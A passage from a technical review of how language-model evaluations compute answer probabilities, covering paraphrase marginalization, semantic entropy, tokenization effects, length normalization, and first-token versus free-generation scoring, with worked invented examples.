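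Paraphrasing only the correct options raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and paraphrasing only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12. Some of this change is automatic, because an option that gets the best score among its wordings can't score lower than it did originally. The results show how much accuracy depends on wording, but they don't show that the model knew the answers to another 8% of the questions. Paraphrasing every option is the fairer test, and it mainly removed differences between models rather than raising their accuracy.

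Scoring each answer by its most probable wording can give a different result from summing the probabilities of all its wordings. In the invented example, the right answer's best wording has a probability of 0.05 and the wrong answer's has 0.10, so the wrong answer still wins. Janeiro and colleagues argue that a maximum tests whether a model knows a fact in any form, while an average or a sum tests whether it handles every form. The second claim is true of an average of log-probabilities, which one awkward paraphrase can drag down, but not of a sum of probabilities, because an improbable wording adds almost nothing to it.

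In their comparison, the maximum and the sum gave similar results. On the harder half of ARC, the eight-billion-parameter English model scored 56.7% with the maximum, 57.3% with the sum and 52.3% with the average. Six wordings together can have at most six times the probability of the best one, so the maximum and the sum can pick different options only when the options' best wordings have fairly close probabilities.

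A sum, however, depends on the length of the list. An option with twelve paraphrases has an advantage over one with three, even if the difference comes only from the person or program that wrote them. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026), a study of models that receive misleading documents, avoids this by taking the logarithm of the average probability across each list's wordings. But averaging brings back the penalty for having many wordings. In the invented example, the correct answer averages 0.05 and the wrong one averages 0.10.

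### Grouping samples by meaning

Sampling does not require a list. If a meaning has a probability of 0.30, about 30% of random samples will express it, however many wordings share that probability. The exact share varies by chance. With ten samples from the invented example, the right answer outnumbers the wrong one about 79% of the time, ties with it 12% of the time and trails it 9% of the time.

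Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used grouped samples to measure how unsure a model is of its answer. Their measure, semantic entropy, is ordinary entropy with meanings c in place of strings:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over all meanings c

They give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". The entropy over meanings is 0.33 nats, because the two correct wordings have a combined probability of 0.9.

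In practice, they drew ten answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the probabilities in each group. When OPT-30B, a base model, answered questions from the trivia set TriviaQA incorrectly, the ten samples had 3.9 distinct meanings on average, compared with 1.9 when it answered correctly. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 83% of the time. Counting the distinct meanings worked almost as well, at 79%.

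Ten samples can miss some meanings, which makes a model look more certain than it is. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they haven't seen from how many they have seen only once. If ten samples contain four meanings, two of which appear once, the estimated total is 4 × 10/(10 − 2) = 5 meanings. On a set of biomedical questions, a version of this correction roughly halved the squared error of ten-sample estimates, measured against estimates from 100 samples.

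There is evidence that, for base models, these grouped probabilities help predict whether an answer is correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled answers at temperature 1 from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and had another model reduce each answer to a short standard form. They then checked whether the models were calibrated, meaning that when 70% of a model's samples agree on an answer, for example, that answer is right about 70% of the time. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated either.

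Their explanation starts from next-token training. If a model gave its top answers a probability of 70% when they were right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of every wording of those answers. Training should produce this improvement if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Models often can't predict this before working through a problem. Post-training has other objectives, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

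Kuhn and colleagues found that a sampling temperature of 0.5 was best for separating right answers from wrong ones. Sampling at that temperature sharpens the model's distribution, so the probabilities of meanings estimated from those samples may differ from the model's own.

### Deciding when two texts mean the same

Grouping answers by meaning requires a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The question is needed because "Paris" alone doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris". A smaller model trained to recognize implication made these decisions. On 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of questions about passages.

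Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found much larger errors on harder pairs. Implication models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. This error splits one meaning into several and makes a language model look unsure. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn texts into vectors for comparison, made the opposite error. They gave a similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact, which merges a right answer with a wrong one.

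Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for this purpose, and it improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons. Their training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent. This fails when a question has several correct answers with different meanings, such as helium and oganesson in the earlier example.

Whether two wordings count as the same sometimes has no single right answer, because it depends on what is being studied. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a language model to group answers, ten at a time, and instructs it to ignore expressions of confidence, so "I think it's Jupiter" counts as "Jupiter". This makes sense for counting factual answers, but a study of how firmly models assert things would need to keep the two separate. Hu and colleagues, who study grammar, treat the choice of phrasing as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the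 children" and "Sam gave the children presents" can be different messages, although a fact-checker would group them together.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) goes further and argues that paraphrases are usually similar in meaning but not identical, so there is no reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities. Summing the probabilities of different wordings doesn't require those probabilities to be similar, but it does require a clear way to decide which wordings share a meaning. Small differences can add up over a chain of paraphrases until the first and last no longer mean the same thing.

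### Long answers

Listing every wording becomes infeasible as answers get longer, and six paraphrases cover almost none of the ways to word a whole paragraph. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, which is why *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) calls the exact calculation intractable.

HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best continuation of a passage, shows some of the difficulty. Its options are longer than most quiz answers. When Janeiro and colleagues scored paraphrases of every option, the accuracy of their eight-billion-parameter English model fell from 54.6% to 51.6%. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are oddly written. A good paraphrase can fix the odd wording that helped models reject them, which may partly explain the drop. The mutual-information correction also did badly on HellaSwag. The largest GPT-3 scored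 53.5% with it, 57.6% with raw probability and 77.2% with the average log-probability per token.

Sampling still works for long answers, but whole answers are often the wrong thing to group. Suppose a model writes short biographies with ten facts each, and gets each fact right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 35% of the biographies are entirely correct, and the rest differ in many ways. Grouping whole biographies therefore makes the model look very unsure, although it is fairly reliable on each fact. Grouping the answers separately for each fact would recover the 90%.

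The framework of Nakkiran and colleagues allows any function that sorts texts into classes, including classes that aren't about facts. A researcher could sort long replies by whether they refuse a request or recommend a particular action. The share of sampled replies in a class then estimates the probability of that class, so no one has to list the possible wordings. With 100 samples, the standard error for a class with a probability of 0.30 is about 0.05.

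Rare outputs are harder to measure by sampling. If one reply in 10,000 recommends a harmful action, 100 samples have about a 1% chance of including such a reply. The probability of a specific harmful reply can always be computed, and it is a lower bound for the whole class, since a meaning is at least as probable as any of its wordings. This bound may be informative for a short reply, but for a long one it could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ even if the model recommends the action in half of its replies.

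## How tokenization changes the score of a string

The same wording can usually be split into tokens in many ways, and the usual score covers only one of them, so a score can leave out other tokenizations as well as paraphrases. Tokenization also affects where a word ends, what a model can write after a prompt and how an evaluator measures length. Some of these effects are tiny, but one misplaced space can lower a probability by a factor of two million.

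### Many token sequences for one string

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. To build a vocabulary, the algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. It then repeatedly merges whichever pair of neighbouring tokens is most frequent into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so it always produces the same sequence for the same text, which researchers call the canonical tokenization.

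The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary after each merge, so other token sequences can spell the same text. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, where the string "cab" has four tokenizations: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. Vocabularies also often contain a word both with and without a space in front (*Say Anything but This*, 2026), so " Saturday" can be one token or a space followed by "Saturday".

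A model can generate any of these sequences. The probability of a string s is therefore a sum, called the marginal probability:

P(s) = Σ P(t), summed over every token sequence t that spells s

Suppose a model gives the single token cab a probability of 0.02. The same string can also be produced as ca/b, with probability 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, as c/ab, with probability 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or as c/a/b, with probability 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00001. The string's total probability is 0.02008, so scoring only the canonical tokenization, cab, misses 0.4% of it. Including the other tokenizations changes the log-probability from −3.912 to −3.908, a difference of 0.1%.

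### How much the canonical score misses

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for summing a string's probability over its possible tokenizations. In their view, a score based on one tokenization depends on the tokenizer as well as the model, and a poor split can hide what the model has learned. For example, a tokenizer might split "unionizable" into un-ion-izable in a text about trade unions.

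They trained English and German models on news and estimated the sum from 128 tokenizations of each document. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per word, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Summing lowered perplexity by about 0.3% on English news from the same source as the training data, up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts, and up to 0.9% on German web pages.

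Chirkova and colleagues made similar estimates for GPT-2 and for BLOOM, a multilingual model. Summing over tokenizations improved the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, but by 1.6% for GPT-2 on Twitter posts, 2.0% for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches and 1.3% for BLOOM on Basque. The improvement came at least partly from long, complex words. Their procedure sampled the canonical tokenization with a probability above 0.999 for 90% of the words in Wikipedia articles, but below 0.5 for words such as "temnospondyls".

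These percentages are not on the same scale as Cao and Rimell's. A fall in perplexity from 179 to 176 is a change of less than 0.4% in log-likelihood. But in a long text, a small percentage change in log-likelihood can be a large change in probability. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia was 0.005 bits per character. At that rate, summing over tokenizations multiplies the probability of a 50-character sentence by 1.19 and that of a 1,000-character passage by 32.

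Nobody can compute the sum over all tokenizations exactly for long texts. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their own abstract. They prove that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. In their proof, each tokenization of a specially built string represents one assignment of true and false to the formula's variables, and the number of assignments that make the formula true can be calculated from the string's total probability. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good estimates for ordinary text.

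The paper's own estimates of a string's probability were never meaningfully higher than the canonical score, but single words can be exceptions. Google's Gemma model gave 0.518 of the probability of " tongueless" to the split tongue/less and 0.474 to the canonical split, which ends in uel/ess.

Geh and colleagues also found that including other tokenizations could raise accuracy on multiple-choice questions, in one case from 30.8% to 33.1%. The gains appeared with few samples, before the estimates settled close to the canonical scores, and the researchers chose the sample count that had worked best on a separate set of questions. These gains therefore don't show that the exact sum ranks answers better.

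Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, object to scoring non-canonical tokenizations. Training text contains only canonical sequences, so a perfectly trained model would give every other sequence a probability of zero. Real models can't do this because softmax never produces an exact zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that canonical scores therefore add up to less than one over all possible strings. One remedy in that paper is to divide each canonical score by the total of all of them. This leaves the ratio between any two strings' scores unchanged, whereas summing over tokenizations can change it.

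### Where a word ends

Most tokenizers attach the space between two words to the front of the second word, so the tokens of "I was a mat" are "I", " was", " a" and " mat". Nothing marks the end of "mat", so the model may continue with "ron" to make "matron". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) uses "mat" and "matron" to show that the common method of computing word probabilities is faulty.

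Suppose a model gives " nurse" a probability of 0.90 and " mat" 0.10 after "I was a". After " mat", it gives "ron" 0.95 and all tokens that begin a new word a combined 0.05. In this example, "nurse" and "matron" are always complete words. The common method multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens, which gives 0.90 for "nurse", 0.10 for "mat" and 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 for "matron".

These probabilities add up to 1.095, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives can't total more than 1. The method counts "matron" twice, because the 0.10 for " mat" includes the cases in which "ron" follows. It also ranks "mat" above "matron", although this model writes "matron" 19 times as often.

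Oh and Schuler correct this by moving the probability of the space from the front of each word to its end:

P(word | context) = P(tokens of the word | context) × E(context and word) / E(context)

Here E is the probability that the next token begins a new word. Multiplying by E after the word accounts for the chance that the word ends there. Dividing by E before the word removes the chance that the previous word ended, which that word's own probability now includes. In the example, E is 1 after "I was a" and 0.05 after "I was a mat", so "mat" gets a probability of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the probabilities of the three words add up to exactly one.

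The error also affects the next word. If " in" has a probability of 0.025 after " mat", it looks surprising, but only because "ron" takes up so much of the probability. With the correction, "in" has a probability of 0.025/0.05 = 0.5. The two words together have a probability of 0.0025 under either method, so the correction only redistributes the surprisal between them.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently derived the same correction. Their E also includes the end of the text, as well as tokens that begin with punctuation if the researcher counts punctuation as separate from words. The first word of a text needs a slightly different formula because it usually has no space before it. Tokenizers that mark the ends of words instead of the beginnings mostly avoid the problem.

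The correction matters to psychologists who use surprisal to predict how long people take to read each word. Oh and Schuler found that it made surprisal a worse predictor of reading times, while Pimentel and Meister found a small but consistent improvement. Oh and Schuler suspect that differences in the statistical analysis explain the disagreement. When Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier studies with the correction, the measured values changed but the conclusions did not. Oh and Schuler expect the correction to have the largest effects next to unlikely spaces, such as where a model gives a high probability to a comma but the text has none. The common method then includes the surprisal from the missing comma in the following word's score.

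### The boundary between prompt and answer

Software usually tokenizes a prompt before the model continues it, so no token can start in the prompt and end in the reply. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequences with GPT-2 and the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gives " one" a probability of 0.98 and completes the proverb. If the prompt ends with a space, the probability of "one" is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and greedy decoding continues with "ills of the world".

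In the training text, the tokenizer almost always merges "one" and the space before it into the single token " one". A separate space token is therefore strong evidence that the next word is not "one".

Better training doesn't remove the error that tokenization can introduce into a model's probabilities. Phan and colleagues imagine texts made only of the letters A and B, in which an A is followed by a B 30% of the time. Their tokenizer has the tokens AA, A and B and always takes the longest match. It turns two As in a row into AA, so the token A can only come before a B. Given the prompt "A", a perfect model of the tokenized text will predict B with certainty, although the correct probability is 30%.

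English prompts usually avoid the problem if they end in a complete word without a trailing space, because tokens rarely cross from one word into the next. Chat formats also avoid it by placing special tokens between prompt and reply. However, *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. German compounds can cause the same problem. "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" and "gelb", but a tokenizer may split it into "E", "igel" and "b".

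Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. When this beginning stopped at a token boundary, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 continued correctly for 93.9% of Chinese examples. When it stopped at the end of a word but in the middle of a token, accuracy fell to 15.4%, and the log-probability of the correct next token was lower by 7.5 on average, equivalent to a factor of about 1,800 in probability. For computer code, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 5.1%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text.

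A trailing space in the prompt can also distort the scores of candidate answers. If a prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, and the evaluator then scores "Paris", the resulting token sequence is one that almost never appeared in training. The evaluator should end the prompt at "Answer:" and score " Paris", with the space included.

### From tokens to characters

A common fix, called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate a replacement that begins with the removed text. In the proverb, this removes the space and lets the model generate " one". But removing one token is sometimes not enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". If only "l" is removed, the most probable token that fits after " wor" is "l" again, and the model writes "worlwide".

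Vieira and colleagues instead convert the model's token probabilities into character probabilities. Their method considers every token sequence that spells the prompt, including those whose last token runs past its end. They call this set the covering of the prompt. The covering of "Hello, worl" includes the sequence Hello, comma, " world". The probability that a text begins with a given string is the total probability of that string's covering, and the next character follows by division:

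P("d" | "Hello, worl") = P(text begins "Hello, world") / P(text begins "Hello, worl")

At the level of characters, moving a space from the start of a continuation to the end of the prompt can't lower the continuation's probability. The probability of "one" after "the " is the probability of " one" after "the", divided by the probability of a space after "the". Dividing 0.98 by a number no larger than one can't make it smaller.

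The covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 token sequences, but the one that ends in " world" accounts for 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues therefore keep only the most probable sequences at each step. In tests on four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, keeping more than about eight groups of sequences did little to improve accuracy further. The method also gave a lower average surprisal per byte than canonical scoring, because it includes other tokenizations. It can compute the probability of a word together with its ending, so one conversion deals with all three errors, but it requires more computation.

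*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) presents ByteSampler, a related method that leaves the model's distribution unchanged except for sequences the tokenizer could never produce. In Xu and colleagues' repetition test, ByteSampler raised Qwen3's accuracy to 100% for Chinese, German and code, and needed about one extra pass through the network per prompt. Token healing reached 99.1% for Chinese and 83.2% for German.

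### Answers of unequal length

Even when log-probabilities are computed correctly, comparing totals often selects the shortest answer, as Biderman and colleagues warn, because the total falls with length. Many evaluators therefore divide the total by the answer's length in tokens, characters or bytes.

Tokenization can change which answer scores higher when log-probabilities are averaged per token. In the earlier question about submerging oneself in water, suppose a model gives "puddle" a log-probability of −6.0 and "whirlpool bath" −9.8. Its tokenizer splits "puddle" into two tokens and "whirlpool bath" into three, so the averages are −3.0 and about −3.27, and "puddle" scores higher. Another model gives both strings the same probabilities, but its tokenizer splits "whirlpool bath" into four tokens. That raises the average for "whirlpool bath" to −2.45, so it scores higher than "puddle".

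| Score (invented) | "puddle" | "whirlpool bath" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −6.0 | −9.8 | "puddle" |
| Per token, first tokenizer | −3.00 | −3.27 | "puddle" |
| Per token, second tokenizer | −3.00 | −2.45 | "whirlpool bath" |
| Per character | −1.00 | −0.70 | "whirlpool bath" |

The two models assign the same probability to every string, but their per-token scores select different answers. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) reports that the developers of a widely used evaluation program raised this objection to per-token scores. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead avoids the problem. For the same reason, researchers who compare models on running text often use bits per byte, which *TokEval* defines as the total surprisal in bits divided by the number of bytes in the original text.

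The total score measures the probability that the model writes exactly this answer, and here "puddle" is about 45 times as probable. The normalized score measures how predictable the answer is per character, on average. A long answer with an unlikely beginning and an obvious ending can have a high normalized score even if the model would almost never write it.

The scoring rule varies by task. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the usual totals for BLiMP, per-character scores for HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and the mutual-information correction for OpenBookQA. *OLMES* (2024) notes that per-token and per-character scores differ little when the answers are fairly long or similar in length.

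*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the normalization rules on 26 base models with two billion parameters each. The researchers looked for scores that rose steadily during training, stood out from chance and ranked models consistently. Per-character scores won 55% of the comparisons, a small advantage. The mutual-information correction separated these models from chance well but tracked their progress poorly. These criteria show how useful a score is for following training, not whether it measures knowledge correctly. In one case, two evaluation set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, but they differed in several ways besides normalization.

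### What cancels in a minimal pair

Many of these errors shrink or vanish when a researcher compares two nearly identical sentences. In the "keys to the cabinet" pair, the shared opening cancels out, and so does any error in scoring it. Dividing all canonical scores by their total doesn't change the comparison either. Including the probability of other tokenizations leaves the comparison unchanged only if it raises both strings' probabilities by the same factor. The factors are nearly equal for common verbs, but they can differ more when one sentence contains a word like "tongueless".

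Over a complete sentence, the leading-space error mostly moves surprisal from one word to the next and leaves the total almost unchanged. But if the researcher scores only the critical word, the error remains, and "mat" will score higher than "matron" wherever the tokenizer splits "matron" in this way.

Scoring whole sentences without a prompt avoids errors at the prompt boundary. When a researcher compares two continuations of a prompt, such an error cancels only if it lowers both probabilities by the same factor. That is unlikely if the tokenizer would have merged the start of only one continuation with the end of the prompt.

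Length affects the comparison between two versions of a sentence when they have different numbers of tokens. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports a test of subject-verb agreement in which some singular verbs had two tokens and their plural forms had one. After the early stages of training, the per-token score always favoured the singular verb, even when the subject was plural.

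This happens because dividing by different lengths undoes the cancellation that makes minimal pairs useful. The five-word opening in the example has a log-probability of −18.64. Suppose that a correct one-token verb follows with probability 0.20 and an incorrect two-token verb with probability 0.02. The totals are −20.25 and −22.56, which reflect the ten-to-one ratio. Per token, they become −20.25/6 = −3.38 and −22.56/7 = −3.22, so the incorrect verb scores higher. The shared opening counts for less in the longer string, as does the probability of the shared message in Hu and colleagues' formula. Per-character scores have a milder version of this fault, since "are" is one letter longer than "is". The total is therefore the better choice for minimal pairs, even when the token counts differ.

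## Choosing from given answers versus answering freely

Evaluators can determine a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in three ways. They can compare the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply, score the full text of each option as a continuation of the question, or let the model write a reply and work out which option it chose. These methods can give different answers even when the tokenization is correct.

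Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and lists A (Sydney) and B (Canberra). A post-trained model begins its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.05 and "B" with 0.03. After "Sure", it chooses Canberra 95% of the time. Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token selects Sydney, although at least 88.5% of sampled replies choose Canberra (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.03). Scoring the city names instead could favour either one, because this compares how likely each name is to start a reply, and the model almost never starts with a name.

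### First letters and written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token choice differs from the choice in the written reply. They tested six post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. Some instructions only asked the model to select one option, while the strictest asked it to start with a single letter. They used a classifier that matched human labels 99% of the time to identify the option chosen in each reply to the survey questions.

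On the survey questions, the first-token choice differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not eliminate it. When the instructions included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, compared with 32% when the instructions asked for a reply starting with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

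Refusals caused part of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 refused about half of the survey questions, but the first-token method, which compares option letters, still produces a choice when the model is about to decline. The same model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its written answers earned no credit there, while the first-token method counted some questions as correct. The written result better describes what a user would have seen, but it doesn't show whether the model could have picked the right options.

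Across MMLU, this model's written answer differed from its first-token answer 51.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 41.0% on written answers and 34.9% on first tokens. For one Mistral model, the answers differed 10.2% of the time, but accuracy differed by only 0.4 points. The two methods can therefore have similar accuracy while disagreeing on many individual questions.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested how well written answers and first-token answers withstand typos, swapped words and reordered options. Written answers were more stable for models with a large mismatch between the two. Google's Gemma 7B, with a mismatch of 56.8%, was 50.8% accurate on written answers and 30.2% accurate on first tokens. When the options were reordered, the entropy of its answers was 0.56 bits for written text and 0.87 bits for first tokens. For the Mistral model with the 10.2% mismatch,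 the entropy was 0.52 bits for both.

Gemma usually began its responses with "Answer:", so the letter was the third token. Scoring the third token instead made the results slightly more stable, but they were still less stable than the written answers.

### Why the first token can carry style

Post-trained models often have a habitual first token, such as "Let" or "First", which they can produce whatever the answer is. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured this by making models start with each of their 20 most probable first tokens in turn and then letting them finish the reply. The tasks were school-level maths problems, and the models included Gemma 4 31B before and after post-training.

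In the post-trained Gemma 4, the probability of a response's first token had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was correct. The most probable first token had an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 3 in 10 million, but accuracy was almost the same with either, at 96.66% and 96.63%. The base model spread its probability more evenly, and its accuracy fell from 70.01% with the most probable first token to 55.30% with the twentieth.

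If a post-trained model gives a probability of 0.995 to an opening like "Let", all the option letters together have at most 0.005. A first-token method then ranks the options by small differences in probability among replies the model almost never writes. However, these maths problems had no lettered options, so the experiment doesn't show how Gemma 4 would respond to a request for a single letter. Accuracy also wasn't fully independent of the opening in every model, since Qwen3.6 27B was 6.3 points less accurate with its twentieth opening than with its first.

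### Tests on newer models

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found that Qwen3 models could begin by answering a different question from the one being scored. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers with only a short note about the passage would answer correctly. The allowed replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of nearly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When it wrote freely, it answered the quoted question with "A" and then gave its forecast, "50", on the next line.

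Evaluation software can rescale the five numbers' probabilities to sum to one, which produces a normal-looking forecast. But across three Qwen3 models, the forecast was higher for a question the reader got right than for one the reader got wrong only 49% of the time, about what chance would give. When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction, the models no longer began their responses with a letter, so the instruction had caused them to do so.

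A common remedy is prefilling, where the evaluator writes the start of the reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) applies it to ordinary multiple-choice questions. When Guo and colleagues prefilled "Out of 100 such readers, about", the forecasts ranked the pairs correctly 62% of the time, better than chance but still weak.

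Guo and colleagues also recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers. A low total is a warning, but the score can still be useful. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability below one in ten million, yet the ratio between them ranked a model's right answers to TriviaQA questions above its wrong ones 86% of the time.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) had models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict how people with given characteristics had answered political surveys. It compared eight ways of obtaining an answer and varied whether the options had letters and which option came first. It measured agreement across these formats on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

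| Method | Agreement across formats, models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| Generation limited to the valid options | 0.74 |
| Free reply, which the model then classifies | 0.76 |

Prefilling helped little here. Generation limited to the valid options did almost as well as free writing, so a stable answer doesn't require an unrestricted reply. Limited generation also predicted people's actual votes significantly better than first-token probabilities did in all three election surveys, but it wasn't significantly better at predicting answers in a survey on social change. Part of its advantage arose because the first-token method's invalid answers counted as errors.

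### Supplied text and self-written text

Scoring full answers avoids option letters, but it still differs from having the model write its own answer. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, scored three possible answers to each of 1,500 university maths questions. The evaluator supplies every token of each answer, a method called teacher forcing. In free generation, the model continues from tokens it has already generated.

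Suppose a solution has 50 steps, and a model has a 98% chance of getting each step right if all the earlier ones are right. When an evaluator scores a correct solution, every step follows a correct beginning, so the model looks 98% reliable at each step. When the model writes its own solution, it gets all 50 steps right only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). After its first mistake, it also has to continue from text that contains the mistake, which scoring a correct solution never tests.

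The two procedures are still consistent, because the total score of a text gives the probability of sampling exactly that text. They become inconsistent when an evaluator averages the score per token, or uses it to choose between two very unlikely answers.

A model can be better than another at predicting a given correct answer without being better at writing one. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) trained small base models to write Nepali in Latin letters. After training, Llama 3.2 3B predicted the reference answers better than Qwen2.5 3B by 0.042 bits per byte, which makes a 300-byte reference about 6,000 times more probable under Llama. But the answers the two models wrote were about equally close to the references, scoring 30.5 and 30.6 on a measure of overlap.

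### Facts that have changed

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared scoring with free generation on outdated facts. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 8,746 cases in which a position such as head of state, chief executive or head coach had passed to someone new. They tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Hossain and colleagues scored the names of a position's old and new holders after a plain question, such as who the head coach of a team is, and after a version that began with "As of" and a date when the new holder was in office. They selected cases in which the old name scored higher without the date, and the new name scored higher with it and reached a minimum score. This left 101 to 596 cases per model. They concluded that in these cases the model had learned the newer fact but preferred the older one.

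They then wrote the date in a different form, such as "In 2022:", and put it before the plain question. The newer name scored higher than the older one in 61% to 81% of the selected cases, depending on the model. When the models answered freely, using greedy decoding on 32 to 87 held-out cases per model, the first line of the reply named the newer holder only 1% to 15% of the time.

| Model, with the date in front | Newer name scores higher | Writes newer name | Writes older name | Writes another name | Names nobody |
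|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 6% | 9% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 15% | 26% | 44% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 15% | 11% | 30% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 1% | 2% | 17% | 79% |

The scoring rate is how often the model scores the newer name above one particular alternative, so random guessing would give 50%. The generation rate is how often the newer name appears in the reply, where the model could write anything else instead. Many replies named nobody, including one that said the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

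Such replies explain only part of the gap. The percentages imply that, across the four models, about 20 replies named the newer holder and 23 named the older one. Even when the models wrote one of the two names, they chose the newer one slightly less than half the time. The comparison is rough because these numbers are small and the scoring rates appear to come from the full set of selected cases.

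One possible cause is that the researchers averaged log-probabilities per token. Suppose the newer name has three tokens with probabilities 0.02, 0.9 and 0.9, and the older name has two with probabilities 0.05 and 0.5. The newer name has the higher average log-probability (−1.37 against −1.84), but the older name has the higher total probability (0.025 against 0.016). The older name also has the more probable first token, so greedy decoding would favour it over the newer name.

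The reverse disagreement also occurred. Cases were selected only if the older name scored higher without a date, yet Qwen2.5 7B wrote the newer name in 21% of its held-out cases and the older name in only 10%. Hossain and colleagues explain that greedy decoding isn't restricted to the two candidates. This accounts for replies that contain neither name, but not for the newer name appearing more often than the older one.

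Averaging could also produce this result, if the newer name has the more probable first token but the lower average. The model's own wording may also matter. The evaluator scores each name as a direct answer to the question, but a model may first write "The head coach of FC Shakhtar Donetsk is", and these extra words can change which name is more probable.

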